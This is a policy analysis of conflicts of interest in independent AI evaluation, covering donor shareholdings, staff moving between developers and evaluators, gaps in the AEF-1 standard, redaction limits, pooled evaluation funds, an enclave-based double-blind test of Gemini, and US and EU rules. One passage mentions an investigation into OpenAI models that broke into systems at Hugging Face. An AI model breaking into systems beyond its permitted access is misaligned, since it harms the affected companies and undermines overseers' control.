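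Some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, a defence that Bak-Coleman anticipates. This removes most of the personal profit but can leave the evaluator's income tied to the developer's success. If a foundation holds 40 per cent of its assets in one developer and the shares halve in value, it has 20 per cent less to give away and might cut funding to the evaluators it supports.

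Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 made these questions more pressing for any donor who still owned shares. If a critical report lowered the share price by 1 per cent, a donor with $1 billion in Anthropic would lose $10 million and could see the loss within minutes. Before the flotation, a donor could reasonably answer that private shares were hard to sell. Selling is now easier, once any agreed waiting period for early investors has ended.

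Readers mostly can't tell which donors kept their shares. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, allows evaluators' donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Funders have rules for their own staff. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators to report conflicts, and its lawyers can recommend an independent reviewer or remove the person from the decision. These rules cover grant officers' conflicts, but a wealthy backer's investments need a separate disclosure.

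Donors can also push an evaluator towards alarming conclusions. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht notes that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. Those groups are in effect arguing for work that would go to their sister organisations. He describes a related conflict in California, where Dan Hendrycks helped draft SB 1047, an AI safety bill, while involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the conflict reduced political support for the bill.

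Leicht argues that evidence of frightening abilities can help a developer's marketing by making its model look powerful. Developers can encourage such results through the access they give evaluators and the findings they feature in system cards. An evaluator that wants to please a developer might therefore exaggerate what a model can do and judge its safeguards leniently, so a dramatic finding about abilities doesn't prove that the evaluator is independent.

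### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

A rated firm's competitor sometimes owns part of the evaluator. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internal workings of AI models, and OpenAI has named Goodfire as an assessor. Goodfire could in theory please Anthropic by judging OpenAI harshly. Any payment from OpenAI would give Goodfire a reason to be lenient, but OpenAI's policy doesn't show whether Goodfire accepted one.

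A small shareholder can't usually dictate what a company publishes, and OpenAI was free to choose another assessor. OpenAI's power to approve assessors' publications also gives it some protection against an unfair attack. The risk to readers would be greater if Goodfire ever compared the two developers. The study of Moody's shareholders found that a rating agency can favour companies in which its owners have invested, and here the owner would itself be one of the companies compared.

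The stake could also affect how much the assessor sees. A developer worried about its secrets reaching a competitor may withhold details of an unreleased model, even if the assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement. The evaluation could then be less thorough without anyone intending to bias it. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid competitors from controlling them.

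### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

Bak-Coleman also traced the careers of people at the Forum's twelve member organisations. Many had worked for AI companies, other evaluators, or charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. His examples include Page Hedley, who leads the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and also ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR.

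Such a map can't show whether a connection biases someone for or against a company. Former employees may feel loyal to a company, or they may have left because they distrusted it. Hedley helped organise a 2025 open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, so it would probably be wrong to assume that his time at OpenAI biases him in its favour.

A former employee's shares in a developer are easier to interpret than their loyalties, because anyone who kept stock gains when its value rises, whatever they now think of the developer's management. Bak-Coleman expects some former employees to answer that they have sold their shares. An evaluator could settle the matter by publishing, for each assessment, whether anyone who worked on it still held shares in the developer.

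Future jobs are a bigger worry than past ones because a developer can withdraw a job offer but can't take away someone's employment history. Credit analysts inflated the ratings of firms that were about to hire them. Bak-Coleman imagines a company offering its evaluator a job at four times his salary halfway through the evaluation. He argues that AEF-1's employment check would miss that offer, as well as a recent job or past consulting.

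There are few public records of evaluators' talks with AI companies about jobs. The closest example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index's note about a researcher who joined Google. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the remaining ones in its reports on companies. This works for job talks only if staff tell METR about them, and many people would prefer to keep such conversations from their employer.

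METR's conflict policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman, tells staff to write down the full details of any conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks many evaluators would fail this test if it were applied to their funding and careers as a whole. His argument is mainly about whether the public can accept these organisations as independent, and he doesn't claim to have found a case where a funding or career tie changed a verdict.

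METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

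If so, the board seat itself couldn't have been a conflict during the work. But appointments usually follow some discussion, so a fuller answer would also have included the date OpenAI first approached him. Readers could then apply METR's own test without guessing.

METR has also disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with similar ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

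According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to judging its models. This is a strong argument against banning former employees from working as evaluators. Brundage and colleagues could name only a handful of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee, who presumably knows how the company trains and tests its models, had just left to join METR.

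The argument is weaker about who works on a particular assessment. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, and its large study of Anthropic needed the equivalent of two and a half people. Not all 27 have the right skills, but METR should often be able to keep someone with a close tie to the developer off a project. A conflicted expert could also explain how the developer's systems work and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

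### How to test whether the ties change verdicts

Funding maps and staff histories show who might have a reason to bias a verdict. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to compare verdicts on the same model from evaluators with different ties. Anthropic has created an unusual opportunity for this comparison by giving similar access to METR, which it doesn't pay, and Accenture, which it does. Both could assess the same safeguard separately and record their conclusions before seeing each other's.

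A single difference between their scores wouldn't prove much, because Accenture and METR also differ in expertise and methods. The comparison would be more convincing if both also assessed a developer with which Accenture had no other business. Suppose that on a ten-point scale Accenture scored that developer half a point higher than METR did, but scored Anthropic a point and a half higher. Accenture's tendency to give higher scores would explain half a point of the gap for Anthropic, and its business with Anthropic might explain the remaining point.

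Baghai and Becker made a similar comparison for Indian credit ratings, but with thousands of firms. Here there are only two evaluators and two developers, so the extra point could easily come from something else, such as Accenture's familiarity with Claude. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison across many models and safeguards. It would help if developers let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ, as the Forum asks in its letter.

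If OpenAI named the assessors that accepted its money, researchers could check whether those assessors reported fewer problems than the ones that declined it. But the assessors that decline may be stricter to begin with, so it would be better to compare one assessor's reports before and after it started accepting payment, as the study of S&P in the 1970s did.

The existing record is probably too small to show whether financial ties make evaluators lenient, unless the effect is large. Suppose half of the roughly 166 outside evaluations in the ICML map came from evaluators with a financial tie to the developer, and evaluators without one reported a serious problem half the time. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting leniency only if evaluators with a tie reported a serious problem about 29 per cent of the time or less. The gap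 would have to be even larger because the same evaluators appear repeatedly.

Developers could make later studies easier by stating, for each outside evaluation in a system card, who paid, how much, whether the evaluator received free credits, and whether anyone involved had discussed a job with the developer. Researchers would also need the evaluator's original verdict, because the developer might have softened it in the summary.

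## Proposed rules for independent AI raters, and the evidence for them

Nobody can yet measure reliably whether a tie to a developer changes a rater's verdicts, so most proposed rules try to remove the tie or disclose it. Each rule addresses only one kind of dependence. For example, a public fund that pays an evaluator's fee doesn't prevent a developer from refusing the evaluator access to its next model.

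| What the rater depends on | Proposed remedy | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the next model | A legal right of access, or a duty to admit any qualified evaluator | Draft EU rules cover the European Commission's own tests; other evaluators rely on invitations |
| Fees from the developer | A fund that chooses and pays the evaluator | Pollution audits in Gujarat |
| Other business with the developer | A ban on selling other services to a rated firm | American financial auditors, since 2002 |
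| Jobs and shares | Waiting periods, and keeping conflicted staff off a project | Medical guideline panels limit conflicted members' votes |
| Permission to publish | Narrow redaction rights that expire | METR can disclose that a developer redacted something |
| The developer's promise not to train on the test | A test whose questions the developer never sees | One small Gemini model, in August 2026 |
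| Commissions on sales | Disclosure for each product reviewed | A related US rule covers review sites that a seller controls |

### AEF-1 and its gaps

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published its AEF-1 standard on 4 December 2025 (Transluce, *Governance*). METR staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore wrote their own rules, and they have an interest in rules they can already meet. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, were early adopters.

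AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It also requires that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator. AEF-1 covers access and transparency too, but the Forum used its September 2026 letter to spell out what embedded evaluators should be free to publish.

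AEF-1's checklist covers only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this leaves out recent jobs and job offers. One METR employee worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, soon after leaving OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and was credited in its GPT-4o system card later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

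The most troubling example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, during which one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company. The checklist answer, that nobody on the team worked at Anthropic, was still correct. METR disclosed the job discussions itself, though the question didn't require it to, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures. But disclosure doesn't correct a biased verdict, and METR could have kept the evaluator off the project.

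These gaps are easy to close. The journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. A question in AEF-1 covering a similar period would reveal past employment and consulting, and a second question could cover job talks.

Bak-Coleman's objection about control by competitors, which AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid, can also be answered with a stricter rule that American heart associations apply to the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company whose drug competes with the one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An evaluator could apply the same rule to its own staff.

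His objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but every evaluator hopes so, and readers learn nothing about how much that hope influenced the report. Donors' stakes in AI companies are easier to deal with. AEF-1 could require evaluators to name every donor who gives more than a set amount and ask each one whether it owns shares in the developer. Some donors would refuse to answer, and the evaluator could report that.

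The Forum's response has been limited. After Bak-Coleman criticised its members' funding on 28 November 2026, people involved in the project sent him AEF-1, and he wrote his second post about it on 3 December. The Forum had already conceded in its September letter that "far more work will be necessary".

### What the Forum wants evaluators to be free to publish

The AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers could redact a report only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

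The time limit matters more than the list of reasons for redacting. The list might well have allowed Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment, since details that could help rival developers probably count as intellectual property. But with a time limit of, say, 18 months, outsiders could eventually check METR's judgement against the evidence. Methods for training AI lose commercial value quickly, so publishing the details after a delay would harm Anthropic less than publishing them immediately.

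*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests similar terms. The developer would have a narrow right to redact reports, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the missing material affected its conclusions. The evaluator would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and the developer would publish a plan for acting on them. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board, so managers couldn't ignore a bad report without the board knowing.

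SecureBio already publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Publishing separately protects those findings if a developer gradually softens the evaluator's summary while editing it for a system card.

But a right to publish doesn't help evaluators answer questions they couldn't investigate. In July and August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

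The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Funding is easier to guarantee than continued invitations, because a developer that stops inviting an evaluator can say it wanted different expertise, and nobody could prove otherwise.

A fixed-term contract would help only a little. In the earlier example, a harsh verdict carried an expected loss of 10 from lost access, and a softened one carried an expected loss of 7.5. If a contract guaranteed access for two years, and the evaluator discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, the expected loss from a harsh verdict would fall to about 8.3. The evaluator would still lose less by softening the verdict, and the incentive to do so would grow as the contract neared its end. Someone other than the developer would have to decide on renewal.

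### Waiting periods, revenue limits and bans on other business

In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't choose whichever auditor accepts the weakest conditions.

The studies of credit analysts support a waiting period before a rater's employees can join a firm they rated, though they didn't test one. The case is weaker for making former employees of developers wait before joining a rater. It would be enough to bar them from rating their former employer's models until they have sold their shares and a year or two has passed.

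Limiting the share of income an evaluator can earn from one client would reduce its loss if that client left. Such a limit would be difficult to apply to evaluators of the most advanced models. A 15 per cent limit would require at least seven clients paying equal amounts, and the Future of Life Institute found only nine developers to grade. An evaluator could also meet the limit by taking consulting work in other industries, as a large consultancy does, and still be just as keen to keep a developer's business. Nor would the limit address evaluators' reliance on developers for access to their models, since an evaluator such as METR, which earns nothing from developers, would easily meet it.

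A ban on ancillary services has better evidence, which comes from the Indian credit ratings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators sell no advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate. It cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars American financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services. The recommended ban would rule out Accenture's current arrangement with Anthropic. It would also stop smaller evaluators from being paid to fix the safeguards they test. Some developers would regret that, because the people who found a flaw often know best how to repair it.

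A public register of conflicts of interest would mainly help researchers, as India's disclosure rule did. It should record each evaluator's income from each developer, other business, free credits, and relevant jobs and shares.

All these rules need someone to enforce them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of American financial auditors. Re-checks were an important part of the Gujarat reform, and an inspector of AI auditors could likewise repeat a random share of their tests. However, companies overseen through the PCAOB still choose their own auditors, so copying it would make leniency riskier without removing the incentive for it.

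### A fund that chooses and pays the evaluator

Pooled funding lets developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, so six companies would raise $60 million to $300 million a year. The fund would select and pay assessors and rotate them after a set period.

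An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start it, because the Forum already had a smaller AI Safety Fund that an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed at first. That would be quick, but the Frontier Model Forum represents developers, and voluntary contributors could leave if they disliked the results. (Koivula worked at the Future of Life Institute and Tlaie at SaferAI, both of which rate developers.)

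*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes compulsory contributions instead. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A public authority would approve its budget, and a protected reserve would pay for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding documents. The researchers who wrote the paper come from organisations that would probably benefit from more demand for evaluation, but separating these roles is sensible regardless.

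The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one clearinghouse accredit and fund evaluators. Having a single body is simpler, but an evaluator that offended it could lose its accreditation and funding together. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes spreading this risk by using non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, so that no auditor depends on any one funder. Developers would submit a model at least a week before release, and the auditor would commit to publishing the results at launch.

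Existing institutions show that companies can fund research and reviews without choosing the research or the reviewer. Carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, but its committees choose and review research separately from the sponsors. Drug companies have paid fees for the US government's review of their products since 1992, but they don't pick the reviewer. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority orders an outside review of a firm, the firm always pays, but the regulator can appoint the reviewer itself.

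Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, is a more cautionary example. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends. This protects individual members well and makes it hard for Meta to punish them for one decision. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, so Meta can still let it run out of money.

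The UK's AI Security Institute already runs on government funding, which avoids taking extra money from industry. But a new government could cut the institute's budget or change its priorities.

A fund can assign evaluators at random, as the organisers did in Gujarat, but how much this helps would depend on the details of the draw. Developers will want to exclude evaluators they consider a security risk. If a developer could strike one name from a list of four without explanation, each evaluator would have an incentive not to be the harshest of the four. An independent body should therefore decide on such objections. Random assignment also can't stop an evaluator's staff from hoping for jobs with the developer they are assigned to, so a fund would still need rules for staff.

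### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google and AVERI reported a test in which Google couldn't see the prompts and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google had released a year earlier, on unused prompts from AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

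The test took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. In MINT Research's account, Google and AVERI first had to approve the code that the enclave would run. Each had trade secrets in its code, so software from the non-profit OpenMined let them hide parts of it. The software checked that the hidden parts used only permitted functions, none of which could send data out. The hardware then produced a signed statement, known as an attestation, of what code was running. The encrypted prompts and weights entered the enclave only after that. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

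This replaces a promise, such as the one OpenAI gave about FrontierMath, with a technical barrier. A developer that never sees the questions can't train on them, so an evaluator can reuse them for the next model.

The barrier was incomplete because "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", as the technical report put it. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from openly available components had proved too much work. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it. Nobody outside Google could reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so anyone who suspected Google of cheating would have to trust Google for part of the proof. A reader would also want evidence that the enclave used the same weights as the public product. An evaluator could look for differences by sending some less sensitive prompts to both.

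The test ran on one graphics processor, but the most advanced models need many working together. OpenMined and its partners say their next step is larger clusters. They estimate the extra computing at under 5 per cent, citing the chipmaker's measurements, and found that legal agreements and code review were the main expense.

The experiment did little to address the evaluator's incentives. Google had to agree to take part, received a confidential report, and could decline next time. No safety score reached the public. The technique would be most useful combined with a right of access and a duty to publish.

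### Current law in Europe and the United States

The main laws and agreements in force all let the developer choose its evaluator. Where a rule doesn't settle a point, the table shows the usual arrangement when a developer hires an evaluator.

| Rule | Who chooses the rater | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can end the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract | Developer or evaluator |
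| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract | Developer or evaluator |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer must publish a summary | Developer, but it needs an audit every year |
| US rule on review sites | Owner of the site | Owner of the site | Owner of the site | Owner of the site |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Depends on the contract | Developer or auditor |
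| Compulsory pooled fund (proposal) | Fund's administrator | Developers, through fees | Every evaluation produces a public statement | Fund's administrator |

Developers choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in the circumstances the code sets out, and must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. The effect of this rule depends largely on who counts as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on that question.

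The Commission can also examine models itself. In its comments on draft rules for these examinations, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a clause that would give the Commission access to weights, hosting infrastructure and everything that a developer's own employees can use. This is the most direct of the proposed remedies for access dependence, because a developer couldn't lawfully refuse the next examination after a harsh one. But it would protect only the Commission's own work, and a developer could still refuse access to a non-profit that tests by invitation after a harsh report.

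California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want this status need the designation by 2028, but the law doesn't require developers to use a designated organization. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The state's existing fines for breaking a safety framework could presumably apply to a developer that promised outside tests in its framework and then skipped them.

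Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 1 January 2028 will require advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission a yearly audit of their compliance. The auditor must be competent and "financially independent" of developers. Read strictly, that phrase would exclude any auditor paid for the audit, which can't be what the legislature intended, so a regulator or court will have to decide how much other business an auditor can do with developers.

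Connecticut's pilot programme, which lawmakers passed in May 2026, creates a different problem. The state will approve up to five evaluators, and a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. A favourable result would be useful in court even if no customer believed it, much as investment rules made high credit ratings valuable to issuers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". One federal draft would add to that danger by making licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity would encourage cautious evaluators to enter the market, but it would also protect evaluators who were carelessly lenient.

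A US rule bars companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. It would stop a chatbot developer from buying a consumer rating site and passing it off as a neutral judge of its products. The rule covers only sites the company controls, so it doesn't apply to a site that only earns commissions from a developer, or to a non-profit that only accepts a developer's donations.

### The White House accord

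The nearest deadline is 31 December 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by then. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both dates implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

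The companies must hire auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards that the auditors will presumably apply, so a developer could choose an auditor partly because it prefers lenient standards. The announcement also left only four weeks for hiring, which will probably favour large firms that already work for these companies over non-profits with a few dozen staff.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain if the accord required accreditation. The question is still good, because the accord relies on companies to choose and pay their own auditors.

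An amendment could fix part of this without new legislation. The task force could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one for each company, which would still pay for the audit. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested a similar rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The task force could also require each auditor to publish its main conclusions. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked its auditor could still leave.

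### Cost, security, scarce experts and capture

Developers object first to the cost. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing. A $10 million evaluation programme would cost a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 2 per cent of its revenue, but would cost one with $20 billion in revenue only 0.05 per cent. A sliding scale of fees would deal with this. Staff time is harder to share out, because only the developer's own engineers can explain its systems. *Embedded Assessments* recommends standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to save some of that time.

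Security is a more serious objection. In a study supported by Google, RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, describes the threats from outside access and the controls that could reduce them. An evaluator's laptop could give a foreign intelligence service a way into a developer's systems. *Embedded Assessments* suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them and limiting what they take off site.

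Some of these controls conflict with independence. The Forum wants evaluators to talk to staff privately and candidly, and an employee may say less about a safety problem if a security officer is listening. Developers could also cite security to refuse an awkward request. *Key Institutional Considerations* would let the developer propose another way to supply the evidence, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision if the two sides disagreed. EU law already gives online platforms a similar right to offer alternatives when researchers request data.

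The shortage of experts limits almost every remedy. Suppose the field has 300 specialists, 30 more arrive from developers each year, and each newcomer must wait two years before evaluating any model. About 60 people would be waiting at any time, equal to a fifth of the workforce. If newcomers were barred only from evaluating their former employer's models, they could all start work at once. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that evaluators form consortia, so that a small organisation with one rare skill can contribute without building a complete auditing business.

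A shortage of evaluators also weakens random assignment. If only two organisations can test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a developer will have little uncertainty about which one will be assigned. The fund would have to spend some of its money training new evaluators before random assignment made much difference.

A central fund could itself come under the influence of the people who pay for it or work in it. Developers who supply its technical advisers could gain as much influence over an AI fund as antivirus vendors had in AMTSO. If a government appoints the administrators, it could exert political control. The evaluators might also capture the fund, since so many of them share backers and views about which dangers matter. *Key Institutional Considerations* criticizes current American proposals for concentrating on catastrophic risks and neglecting everyday harms,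 such as faulty decisions about job applicants.

Developers already have most of the power that critics fear they would gain by capturing a fund, so the risk of capture isn't a good reason to keep the present system. But if a single administrator wrongly excluded a strict evaluator, that evaluator could lose access to every developer at once, whereas today it can look for another client. Two funds with separate boards, each assigning its own evaluator to the most important models, would give an excluded evaluator somewhere else to apply, though they would cost more. Raters that need no one's permission, such as those that test public products through ordinary accounts, could also keep publishing outside the system.
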